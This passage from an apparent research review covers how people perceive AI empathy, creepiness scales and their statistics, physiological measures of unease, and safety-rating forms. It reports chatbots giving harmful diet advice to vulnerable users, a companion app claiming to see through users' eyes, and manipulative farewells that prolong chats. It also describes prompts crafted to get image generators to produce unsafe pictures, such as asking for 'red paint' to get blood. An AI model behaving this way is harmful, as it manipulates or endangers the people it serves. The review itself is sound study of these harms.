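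*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a stricter follow-up experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labeled each one "human" or "AI". People found the replies labeled "human" more empathetic, though less so the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them.

Readers also judged medical advice differently when they believed AI had helped write it, according to *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They rated advice labelled as human slightly more empathic than advice labelled as AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. The label had a similar effect on how reliable the advice seemed, but none on how easy it was to understand.

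In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found little evidence of such a penalty. In the first of their two experiments, 641 people rated advice for somebody whose relationship might be ending. AI-written advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI. The researchers did not count the label's effect as significant because they had set a stricter threshold than usual. Measured in standard deviations, though, this gap is close to the one in the medical study, so the two studies' results may be more alike than their conclusions suggest.

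Another possible reason for the weak effect is that people in the relationship study were reading advice meant for someone else, whereas those in Yin and colleagues' experiment were reading replies to their own troubles. Being told that no person wrote the reply may hurt more when you wanted to be understood. If so, raters who judge other people's conversations will tend to underestimate how a label affects the person in the conversation. The studies also differ in other ways, including topic and the questions asked, so this remains a guess.

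Studies of impersonation suggest that a company that hides the AI label to keep people from feeling unheard may creep them out instead.

People who know they are talking to a machine can still disagree about its manner. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a technology company discussed a stressful situation with a chatbot. One participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another found the chatbot's message kind despite knowing it was automated. The researchers attributed the difference to people's existing attitudes to AI, but they had not asked about those attitudes and relied on remarks that some participants volunteered. The chatbot also adapted its wording to each person, so the two may have been reacting to quite different messages.

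### What state the person is in

The survey by Chandra and colleagues of people with lived experience of mental health problems is the fullest account of how a person's circumstances affect the harm a chatbot does. The researchers used the incidents that participants reported to list 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 circumstances of the user. These circumstances include past trauma, current mood, loneliness, finances and the reason for using the chatbot.

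Many of the behaviours would look mild to a reader who didn't know the participants' circumstances. One participant became upset because the examples in a reply closely resembled their own experiences. Another asked about noises they had heard at home, and the chatbot suggested a link with their past schizophrenia, which left them distrusting their own senses. A third, worried about a friendship, felt that the chatbot dismissed the problem by being relentlessly cheerful.

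The researchers wrote short stories, combining details from several responses, to show how circumstances change the effect. John, still restless after an argument with his sister, asks a chatbot how to cool off. It advises him to express his anger more directly. He thinks this is bad advice and decides not to rely on the chatbot for such things again. Leah, who struggles with her body image, is alone and anxious at midnight. She asks how to take back control of her life, and the chatbot suggests restricting her diet or exercising for hours. She ends up lonelier and in more despair.

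John and Leah receive different advice, although Chandra and colleagues present their stories as examples of one behaviour, giving a harmful suggestion, with two different effects. Leah's advice is more dangerous for almost anybody. Her history makes it worse, but comparing the two stories can't show by how much.

Their story about Jane is a better example of advice that would pass most checks. She is recovering from alcohol dependence and asks a chatbot for ways to manage her cravings late at night. It tells her to contact a support hotline or a professional, and does so again when she rephrases the question. She feels like just another case. A rater checking for the missing referrals that Nix reported might well approve of this reply, but it doesn't acknowledge that Jane is trying to cope. Jane is fictional, but survey participants described similar refusals.

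People in the survey were recalling their own bad experiences, so nobody could check how a different person would have reacted to the same words. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) kept the words fixed but did not measure human reactions. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. An LLM judge scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a user profile written by someone who worked in healthcare or finance.

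For highly vulnerable users, such as those facing debt, isolation and chronic illness together, scores for identical answers dropped from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the answers scored between 5 and 6. The exact size of the drop may be unreliable, because the researchers did not check the language model judge against human experts, and it may give lower scores when a profile lists many misfortunes, whatever the answer contains. The scores also reflect what might happen if someone followed the advice, not how they would feel reading it.

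In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either those that people said they were most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Even with these facts included, the judge rated the models' answers as safer when it did not see the user's profile. Testers therefore can't assume that a realistic prompt contains everything they need to know about the person who wrote it. Microsoft's red team tried to supply such context by having testers play users in distress.

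### One sentence and three readers

Suppose a companion app sends the message "I'm always with you", as Neo does in the beach conversation. A calm adult who knows roughly how chatbots work would probably take it to mean the app is available at any hour. They might find it sweet or a little cheesy, then forget it. The same adult might delete the app if it had just claimed to see through their eyes, as Neo does right before sending the message.

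A woman whose mother died last month could find the message comforting at three in the morning, or it could remind her that the person who used to say such things is gone. In another chat Xu and colleagues showed participants, Casey says she misses her grandmother's hugs, and Neo offers to hug her "like your grandma does". She replies that this makes her even more upset. Casey is invented, but the researchers took the material from their own conversations with commercial companion apps.

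A child might believe the message. Xu and colleagues write that children are more inclined than adults to treat AI as human. In an experiment they describe, eight- and nine-year-olds saw a robot as less human-like and liked it less after learning that it lacked human psychological capacities. A child who hasn't been told that an AI lacks these capacities might be frightened that something in the phone is watching, or delighted to have a friend who never leaves.

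A rater who sees only those four words will probably mark them as harmless, which may be right for the calm adult. The rater would not know about the earlier claim to see through the user's eyes, the mother's death, or the child's belief that someone is there. The rater also would not know whether the app passes on what these people tell it, or what they do after reading the message. Showing the rater the earlier conversation and a description of the reader would help, but the child's case would remain difficult even if the child did the rating, because a delighted child has no discomfort to report.

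## Questionnaires that measure creepiness and discomfort

The quickest way to record that a message felt creepy is to ask the reader how creepy it was from 1 to 5, as McAndrew and Koehnke did for occupations such as clown and meteorologist. Langer and König (2018), in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*, object that the reliability of answers to a single question is hard to assess. A single question also mixes unease with doubt about how to respond, so designers can't tell from a high rating what to fix. The usual remedy is a scale, which is a set of statements about the same construct. People rate each statement, and researchers combine the ratings into one score.

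Woźniak and colleagues published the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale in 2021 to help designers compare new devices, mostly ones that touch the body. The scale is a good example of how researchers build such questionnaires.

### From conversations to eight statements

The researchers began by holding ten focus groups about gadgets. In the first two, eight people tried on two commercial wristbands, a step-counting shoe sole and a prototype that used electrodes on the skin to display muscle activity. The muscle sensor made people most uneasy, so the researchers showed only that device to the other eight groups, made up of 12 younger and 12 older adults.

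From these discussions and earlier research, Woźniak and colleagues concluded that creepy technology has three qualities. Implied malice means the design makes people suspect bad intentions. Undesirability means the device seems out of place or embarrassing. Unpredictability means people can't tell what it will do or how to control it. One participant said of modern devices in general, "I don't even know what it can do".

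Four researchers then wrote 47 statements about these qualities. The list grew to 61 after four outside experts commented. The researchers recruited 209 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each person a picture and short description of one of four prototypes. These included a circuit worn on the hand and a remote-controlled bottom wiper. Everyone rated how much they agreed with each of the 61 statements on a seven-point scale.

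To shorten the list, the researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people answer in similar ways. Suppose people who call a design unethical nearly always think its designer had immoral intentions, but neither answer helps predict whether they know what the device is for. The analysis would treat the statements about ethics and intentions as signs of one underlying factor, and the statement about purpose as a sign of another. Each statement also gets a loading, usually between −1 and 1, which measures how closely its answers follow a factor.

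Factor analysis finds the groups, but researchers decide how many to keep and what to call them. A factor also can't appear unless the questionnaire includes statements about it and participants are shown something that makes their answers differ. None of the four prototypes held a conversation, so the analysis was unlikely to identify what makes conversation creepy.

Woźniak and colleagues kept three factors, which matched the three qualities. They dropped statements that weren't closely related to any factor, or were related to more than one, and kept cutting until they had a short list with consistent answers.

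| Quality | Statement | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Implied malice | "I think that the designer of this system had immoral intentions." | 0.86 |
| Implied malice | "The design of this system is unethical." | 0.72 |
| Undesirability | "Using this system in public areas will make other people laugh at me." | 0.77 |
| Undesirability | "I would feel uneasy wearing this system in public." | 0.85 |
| Undesirability | "The system looks bizarre to me." | 0.70 |
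| Unpredictability | "This system looks as expected." (reversed) | 0.55 |
| Unpredictability | "I don't know what the purpose of the system is." | 0.84 |
| Unpredictability | "This system has a clear purpose." (reversed) | 0.78 |

Answers range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For the two reversed statements, the researcher subtracts the answer from 8, so that a higher number always means creepier. Implied malice has only two statements, so the researcher multiplies their sum by 1.5 to give the three qualities equal weight. Total scores range from 9 to 63.

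None of the eight statements contains the word "creepy", and only the one about wearing the system in public mentions a feeling. The score mostly records beliefs and impressions that tend to accompany creepiness, so someone could feel very uneasy about a well-known product with an obvious purpose and still score it low.

### Cronbach's alpha

If several statements measure the same thing, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Researchers usually check this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

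α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of statements, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When answers rise and fall together, people's totals spread far apart, so the fraction on the right becomes small and alpha gets close to 1. When the answers are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the statements' variances, so alpha is 0.

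Suppose four people read a chatbot's reply and rate three statements from 1 to 7: "I felt uneasy", "I wanted to stop" and "I felt calm". The researcher reverses the scores for "I felt calm", so a 7 becomes a 1.

| Reader | Uneasy | Wanted to stop | Calm (reversed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Chloe | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Variance | 5 | 4 | 5 | 34 |

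The three statements' variances add up to 14, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 14/34), or about 0.88. If the researcher forgets to reverse the answers about calm, the four totals become 10, 8, 16 and 14. Their variance falls to 10, and alpha drops to −0.6.

*Godspeed*, a set of questionnaires for robots, includes a short one on perceived safety. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the researchers first scored its answers about surprise in the wrong direction, and its alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was −0.27. Reversing those answers raised it to 0.72.

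For the creepiness scale, alpha was 0.83 for implied malice, 0.75 for undesirability, 0.80 for unpredictability and 0.74 for all eight statements together. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. Alpha tends to rise as a scale gets longer, but here the full scale scored lower than each of its parts, which suggests that the parts measure rather different things.

A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures what it is named for, since asking whether someone is bored in three different ways would produce a high alpha whatever the scale was called. It can even be a sign that the questions repeat each other. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) reported an alpha of 0.99 for a first draft of 22 questions about robots, which included separate questions about feeling nervous, anxious, stressed, tense and worried.

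### Logging in with brain waves

Woźniak and colleagues tested whether the scale could distinguish a creepy technology from an ordinary one by having 100 new people each watch one of two videos of someone logging in to a computer. The person either typed a password or wore an EEG device, which records electrical activity in the brain. The researchers told viewers of the EEG video that the device recognised users by their brain waves. Earlier research had found that people saw such devices as able to read minds.

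The brain-wave login averaged 35.12 and the typed password 22.24, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether groupings found in one set of people hold in another, and the answers fitted the three-part structure.

Much of the 12.9-point gap between the two logins may come from the embarrassment of wearing an odd device on one's head rather than from fear of mind reading. In the average scores for the three qualities, undesirability accounts for 7.3 points of the gap, unpredictability for 3.6 and implied malice for only 2.0.

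The typed password also scored strangely high for such a familiar technology. It averaged 13 points above the minimum, and answers varied more than for the brain-wave login. Some participants may have clicked without reading. Even the brain-wave login scored just below 36, the score for answering every question neutrally. A score of 30 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and Woźniak and colleagues recommend using the scale to compare technologies in the same setting.

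They also checked that the scale didn't just repeat existing questionnaires about whether people would accept a technology. Overall scores correlated modestly with ease of use (−0.38, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Unpredictability scores correlated more strongly with ease of use (−0.67) than with implied malice (0.43), so people rating unpredictability may partly have been recording that a device looked hard to use.

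Twenty people rated a Hexbug, a small robotic toy, twice, at least two weeks apart. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.82 out of a possible 1, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from 0.65 to 0.91.

### Creepy situations and creepy assistants

Langer and König measured the creepiness of situations instead of devices. Their participants watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a computer freezes and won't restart. The user starts texting a friend for help. Before the user can send it, a stranger named Chris phones from "Computer Solutions" and describes the problem exactly.

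Three hundred Americans watched a video and rated it on 14 statements, which a factor analysis reduced to ten. Five measure emotional creepiness, such as having a queasy feeling, and five measure creepy ambiguity, such as not knowing how to behave. Cronbach's alpha for the whole scale was 0.90 in this sample and 0.87 among 302 Germans who rated the same video.

Separating the two parts proved useful in a third study, with 153 people. Those who found the events in the video clearer reported less ambiguity (a correlation of −0.34), but clarity was not significantly correlated with emotional creepiness (−0.14). Explaining a system may remove people's doubt about it without reducing their unease much. That could be one reason Xu and colleagues' explanation of how the chatbot Neo worked lowered creepiness so little.

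The researchers then tested the scale outdoors. A man and a woman, told to be polite but not smile, approached 128 people in a public place and asked them to rate the experience of being approached. On a seven-point scale, average creepiness was low at both times of day tested, but it rose from about 2.4 between three and six in the afternoon to 2.9 between ten and midnight. The request was the same, so the scale registered a change in circumstances.

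Women reported more creepiness than men, as Langer and König expected. The female experimenter seemed creepier than the male one, although they had expected the opposite. They suggest that people find an unsmiling woman more unusual than an unsmiling man. The study had only one experimenter of each sex, so the difference could equally be due to something else about those two people.

Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues (*Creepy Assistant*, 2023) thought neither scale captured what bothers people about voice assistants such as Alexa, which are always listening and often have a name and personality. They collected statements from 167 papers and four experts, then had 198 people read about a fictional assistant and rate all 88 statements. They kept seven, which had an alpha of 0.90. Three concern the assistant's intentions, including whether it is deceptive. The other four concern control, privacy,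 social behaviour and value, such as whether the assistant collects too much data or offers too little benefit to justify using it. Scores run from 7 to 49.

The first attempt to validate the scale failed. The 100 participants' answers did not fit the expected structure, scoring 0.88 on an index where the researchers wanted at least 0.9. Half of the participants had never used a voice assistant, and they rated an ordinary assistant as creepier than users did (26.00 versus 21.92). When Phinnemore and colleagues repeated the study with 100 people who had all used one, the fit rose to 0.97. An assistant that whispered and corrected itself at odd moments averaged 36.70, and an ordinary one averaged 22.10. Nineteen people rated the creepy assistant twice, a week apart, and their answers were very consistent (0.90).

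The researchers therefore recommend the scale only for people who have given a voice assistant at least one command. This restriction makes the scores less noisy but excludes anyone who finds voice assistants too creepy to try.

Part of the gap of nearly 15 points between the two assistants also comes from the videos, which Phinnemore and colleagues wrote to include material relevant to each of the seven statements. The creepiness scores correlated slightly more strongly with a usability questionnaire (−0.78) than with Woźniak and colleagues' scale (0.68). People who disliked the assistant may have rated it badly on everything.

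### Discomfort around robots

Robot researchers were measuring related feelings well before anyone wrote a creepiness scale. The *Godspeed* questionnaires, published in 2009, are among the most cited in the field. On the perceived safety questionnaire, people rate their emotional state from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. Surprise fits badly with the others because it can be pleasant. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) found that the questionnaire's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was only 0.63, even after reverse-scoring the items that needed it.

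People use the Robotic Social Attributes Scale to judge how well certain words describe a robot. *Exploring Consequential Robot Sound* (2021) explains that the scale has six words each for warmth, competence and discomfort. Warmth and competence come from research on how people judge one another. Discomfort emerged only while researchers were building the scale, and *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) notes that it has no counterpart in measures of how people perceive other people.

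Researchers disagree about what the discomfort score means. Molan and colleagues think it reflects concern about safety, while *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (2022) defines it as the robot's awkwardness. The difference matters to engineers because a clumsy robot and a frightening one need different fixes. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026) uses a shortened version for a robot that coaches people for job interviews. That version has only six adjectives for all three qualities, so it is even less likely to show which interpretation is right.

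Molan and colleagues asked about danger directly. Their final 12 questions cover emotions, physical vulnerability, ominousness and alertness. When people ranked three videos of robots by danger and by safety, the new scale predicted both rankings better than the *Godspeed* scale did. In a test with 21 people, a four-legged robot carried a screwdriver towards each person and dropped it about a metre away. Perceived danger averaged 2.37 out of 6 when the robot moved fast and 2.09 when it moved slowly.

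In *Applying the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale to Social Robots*, Turner, Bowen and colleagues tried the 2021 scale on six commercial robots. The five researchers rated the robots themselves, using photographs, web pages and advertisements. Average scores ran from 25 for KettyBot, a robot waiter, to 32.5 for ElliQ, a companion for older people. Their scores for a single robot differed by as much as 14.5 points, nearly twice the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

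Each rater also ranked the robots from most to least creepy without looking at the scores. For four of the five, the ranking differed considerably from the order based on their own answers. The sample was small and unusual, since the raters were five researchers working on the study, but the mismatch still suggests that the scale misses some of what people mean by "creepy". The raters' notes mentioned faces, eyes that never blinked, and uncertainty about where ElliQ's data went.

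Turner and colleagues also warn against relying on first impressions, because a robot that doesn't seem creepy at first may have unethical practices built into its design, which the scale captures poorly. Familiarity can lower scores too. All five raters had met a KettyBot before, and some said they found another robot, Nao, less creepy because they had seen it on social media.

KettyBot may have scored lowest because its job is obvious. Nobody rated the same robot again after getting to know it, so the study can't show how a first impression changes over time. Woźniak and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how useful their scale is in long-term studies, which is a serious gap for research on companion chatbots that people talk to every day for months.

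### Trying the statements on a chatbot reply

The 2021 scale is hard to apply to a calendar assistant's reply such as "I moved tomorrow's meeting. You'll see why." The user can't wear the reply and is unlikely to fear being laughed at for it. They probably know the purpose of a calendar assistant but are puzzled by the purpose of this message, which the scale doesn't cover. They might find the reply bizarre, but "looks" is an odd verb for a line of text.

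People answer statements even when they don't fit the system being rated. When Phinnemore and colleagues included the 2021 scale in their second test, the statement about feeling uneasy wearing the system in public received the highest average of the eight, even for the ordinary voice assistant (3.82). Turner and colleagues interpreted that statement differently from one another when rating robots. Some took it literally, while others imagined interacting with the robot in public. The answers were still included in the total, which hid these different interpretations.

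Rewording statements, for example to "I don't know what the purpose of this reply is", would help with some of this, though researchers would have to check the factors and alpha again. A bigger problem is that six of the eight statements are about the whole product. Every reply from one chatbot comes from the same designer and product, so answers to those six should hardly change from one reply to the next. A red team trying to find the worst reply among hundreds would learn little from them.

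Langer and König's statements need the least rewording because they describe situations, and a conversation is a situation. A user can sensibly say that they felt uneasy during a chat or didn't know what to expect of it. The statements also avoid the word "creepy", which Woźniak and colleagues say is hard to translate into many languages. The voice assistant scale's statements about deception and social norms would also apply, but those about data collection would be harder to answer because a user can rarely judge from a single reply how much data the company collects. Molan and colleagues' questions about whether a robot was menacing or intimidating could work for text, but those about physical injury mostly could not.

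Studies differ on whether to use the perceived-safety part of the *Godspeed* questionnaire. *Empathic Prompting* (2025) used it for conversations with a language model, but left out the parts about seeming human or alive as more relevant to robots. *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024), which compared a talking robot with an on-screen avatar, left out the perceived-safety part as inapplicable.

Length is another obstacle. A ten-item questionnaire is quick to complete after one video, but a rater judging 200 replies would have to answer 2,000 items. Monteiro and colleagues used only three ratings per inference, which was enough to locate the "creepy corner", but each rating measured a different thing, and a single rating can't show whether it is reliable. Language models can't yet replace human raters either, since *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) found that the models failed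 to rate strangeness as people do.

### Scales made for language models

In 2026, researchers published several scales for language models, but these measure things other than creepiness or discomfort, so a model could score well on all of them and still unsettle people. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) concerns how much people depend on the models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) measures how reliable a model seems. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) presents a 69-item questionnaire and a 41-item version on the personality of chatbots and similar systems, with statements about whether the system is polite or believes everything the user says.

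*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is the best template for a creepiness scale. In the first study, 291 people each read one of 16 excerpts in which a user discussed something stressful with a chatbot. The chatbots' instructions about empathy ranged from none to sharing the user's feelings. Two further studies had 291 and 295 participants. Participants judged a stretch of conversation, which is much closer to what a red team needs than judging a whole product.

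Researchers could build a creepiness scale in the same way, using conversations that people have called creepy and ordinary ones. They should also include replies that are merely rude, wrong or useless. If those scored as high as the creepy replies, the scale would be measuring dislike rather than creepiness. Phinnemore and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Comparing typed and spoken versions of the same replies would also be useful, because *From robots to chatbots* notes that such comparisons are lacking.

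### Skin, heart and pupils

Questionnaires work only if people notice their unease and report it honestly. Participants may instead give the answer they think the researcher wants. Some researchers therefore record bodily signals as well. The most common is skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats even slightly. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) describes such signals as more objective because people can't control them voluntarily.

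Sweat is a poor guide to which emotion a person is feeling. *Multimodal Assessment of Changes in Physiological Indicators when Presenting a Video Fragment* explains that skin conductance usually rises with arousal, whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant. A flattering reply and a threatening one might therefore produce the same reading.

Skin conductance readings in studies of talking agents can't distinguish between people being moved and being unsettled. In *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025), skin conductance responses increased when people talked with an empathetic agent. The researchers took this as a sign of stronger emotion, but some participants said afterwards that they had felt nervous. In *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human*, average skin conductance was higher when an on-screen character spoke with an emotional voice than with a neutral one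 (3.07 against 1.71), but heart rate and skin temperature did not differ.

Measuring sweat can also miss a reaction. *Studying the influence of single social interactions on approach and avoidance behavior* describes two virtual reality experiments in which a character reacted in an unfriendly way. Participants' heart rates rose and then fell, and their pupils widened, but their skin conductance did not differ from when a character was friendly.

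Pupil size is also hard to interpret. In *Pupillary Responses to Robotic and Human Emotions*, people's pupils widened less when uncanny robots expressed emotion. If hostility widens the pupils and uncanniness reduces their response, a tester can't use pupil size to gauge unease. Facial muscles may be more informative. *Positive Emotion Amplification by Representing Excitement Scene with TV Chat Agents* describes measuring the muscles that lower the brow and those that pull up the corners of the mouth, whose activity reflects whether a feeling is pleasant.

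In *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly (2026) recorded people's electrical brain activity as they looked at pictures of robot faces of varying human-likeness, and found surprisingly little evidence of an emotional reaction. One signal followed the dip in how much people liked the faces, but the researchers link it to broken expectations. People who call an uncanny face creepy may be reporting that something seems wrong with it more than that they feel bad. The study only tested reactions to pictures, though, and Roose's bad night after talking to Sydney was plainly emotional.

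The most useful studies collect both questionnaire ratings and physiological measurements. In *Differential Physiological Responses to Proxemic and Facial Threats in Virtual Avatar Interactions* (2025), people reported more discomfort when an avatar stood too close or looked angry. Their skin conductance responses also increased when it stood too close. Discomfort ratings fell as participants repeated the experience, so raters who see many unsettling replies in a row may give the later ones milder scores.

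With chatbots, researchers also have to match each bodily change to something in the conversation. In *Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, 30 students wore sensors while they brainstormed for 25 minutes with either a teacher or an AI chatbot. A rise in heart rate during the session could come from an unnerving reply, a good idea or worry about running out of ideas. Researchers could narrow down the cause by keeping a time-stamped log of the replies and asking students about the moments when their readings jumped.

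The sensors may themselves cause unease. The device that most disturbed Woźniak and colleagues' focus groups was a muscle sensor, and their example of a creepy way to log in was a device that reads brain waves. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording a baseline, as in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, where participants wore the sensors while filling in the first questionnaires, before they met the robot.

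## What safety raters are asked and what they say they feel

Instead of questionnaires like these, most AI safety tests ask raters which categories on a fixed list, such as violence, sexual content and bias, apply to an output, or simply whether the output is safe. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) object in *Just a strange pic* that such forms rarely capture why a rater finds something harmful or whom it would harm.

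Some forms ask about one rule at a time. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters read conversations with a chatbot and marked whether each one broke a given rule. Two raters mentioned skipping a conversation about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. Skipping leaves no rating from that person, so a form like this can miss some of the strongest reactions.

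### Toxicity as a reason to leave

The main score from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1 based on how readers are likely to react. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also scores categories such as threats, insults and profanity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and identifies 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool.

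The definition leaves it unclear whose reaction matters. In an early description, Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, mentions comments that people had called toxic or "likely to make them leave a conversation", which suggests that raters were reporting their own reactions. Under the later wording, raters predict what somebody else would do. A rater who enjoys arguments might stay in a conversation after a comment that they expect to drive others away.

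Hartmann and colleagues also found that the definition didn't match the instructions for the raters whose labels trained the model. The definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but the instructions required only one of the two. Under the instructions, a polite but dull comment that makes people leave could count as toxic, and so could a rude joke that doesn't. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, describe a form that requires both, so different groups of raters may have worked from different definitions.

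Leaving is a doubtful sign of harm. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so the posts must have been holding some people's attention. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested also kept people chatting for longer, and a definition that depends on people leaving would have missed them.

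Raters also seem to disagree more when they predict a reaction than when they identify a type of content. Goyal and colleagues had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a comparison group from neither category judge the same 25,500 news comments. African American raters' average toxicity rating differed from the comparison group's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and LGBTQ raters' did on 12.5%. For threats and profanity, differences that large occurred on fewer than 1% of comments for both groups.

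The form probably accounts for some of this contrast. Raters had four possible answers for toxicity but three for the other categories, which left less room for a gap. Threats were probably also rare in the sample, and people can easily agree that a comment about property taxes doesn't contain one.

### Feeling, describing and judging

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the wording of a question matters. They split 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave everyone the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

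Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.20 in the group asked about their feelings, 0.15 in the group given only a definition, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The definition-only group tended to disagree about the same posts as the group asked about their feelings, so they had probably fallen back on their own views. Evidently, an impersonal question doesn't stop raters from answering with their feelings unless it comes with detailed rules. Many safety forms that look objective may therefore be recording personal reactions without labelling them as such.

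The choice of adjective also affects what people look for. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked people how they decided whether a comment was "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic", and analysed 225 answers. About 10% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned unconstructive or off-topic comments, compared with 3% for "offensive" and none for "hateful". People mentioned profanity more often for "offensive" (21%) than for "hateful" (12%).

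Raters also label the same items differently when they describe them than when they judge them against a rule, as Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms*. For example, a form might ask whether a dog looks aggressive, or whether it breaks a landlord's ban on aggressive dogs. MIT's *Study*, a news article about the research, reports that people found more violations when they were only describing the items. The gap ranged from 8% for images used to judge dress-code violations to 20% for images of dogs. Balagopalan suggested that people may be more lenient when they judge whether someone has broken a rule, but the researchers did not test this. If so, a developer who asks raters whether a picture "contains violence" and treats every yes as a breach of its violence policy will probably count too many breaches.

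People who do not want to see something do not always want it banned. In their main survey, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people each rate 20 comments, asking both whether they would want to see each comment and whether it should be allowed online. In 70% of cases where people did not want to see a comment, they also thought it should not be allowed. Kumar and colleagues did not consider this a strong distinction, but inferring the second answer from the first would be wrong in the other 30% of these cases.

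### Red paint and distorted faces

Wang and colleagues studied the comments raters write when a category form has space for them. They recruited 637 people, balanced by gender, age group and ethnicity, and showed each person about 50 AI-generated pictures with the prompts that produced them. The 1,000 prompt-picture pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts people wrote to get image generators to produce unsafe images.

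Raters scored how harmful or offensive they found each picture and how harmful or offensive others would find it. They then chose reasons from a list: violent content, sexual content, stereotypes or hate, other harm, not understanding the image, or no harm. The instructions called the task highly subjective and told raters to draw on their own values and experiences. Raters left 5,372 optional comments, on 16.8% of the pictures they rated.

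Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned pictures rated as violent, but the next largest share concerned pictures rated as not harmful. Raters expressed confusion in 168 comments. They mentioned sadness 62 times, often about children in danger, poverty or accidents. The word "disgust" appeared 13 times. Raters also expressed anger at stereotypes, and some were amused or called pictures cute.

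These counts don't reliably show how often people felt each emotion. A third of the raters left no comments, while 90 people left more than 20 each, which made up over a third of the total. The count for disgust is also too low, because raters wrote "eww", "yuk" and "gross" as well. Mentioning fear doesn't always mean feeling it. One rater thought a picture was "not as scary as the prompt sounds". The comments are better evidence of the kinds of reaction missing from the list of reasons.

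Distorted faces and misplaced body parts often made raters uneasy, even when the subject of the picture was harmless. They called such pictures "weird", "just odd" or "uncanny". One rater took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain". Another wrote of a different picture that it was "not harmful at all; he just has a bit of a distorted face". Some raters treated the rendering error as a harm. The form had no question about image quality, so a rater troubled by a distorted face could record that only by calling the picture harmful or writing a comment. Wang and colleagues suggest asking about distortion and harm separately.

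One prompt asked for a picture of a sleeping man with red paint over him. Twenty-eight raters gave violence as a reason the picture was harmful, and four marked it as not harmful. All the raters could read the word "paint" in the prompt, but several were thinking of people who would see only the picture. "Scary without knowing it is paint," one wrote. "Most would assume blood." The prompt may also have been a way to get a bloody picture without asking for blood. If so, those raters understood it better than anyone who took it literally.

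This picture gets a high count for violence on a category form. The count is useful, but it doesn't show that the raters' concern depended on whether viewers would see the prompt. A company deciding whether to show the prompt beside the picture would need to know that.

Raters also judged the prompts, although they were told to focus on the images. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." If other raters thought the same but left no comment, some harm scores may partly reflect disapproval of whoever typed the prompt.

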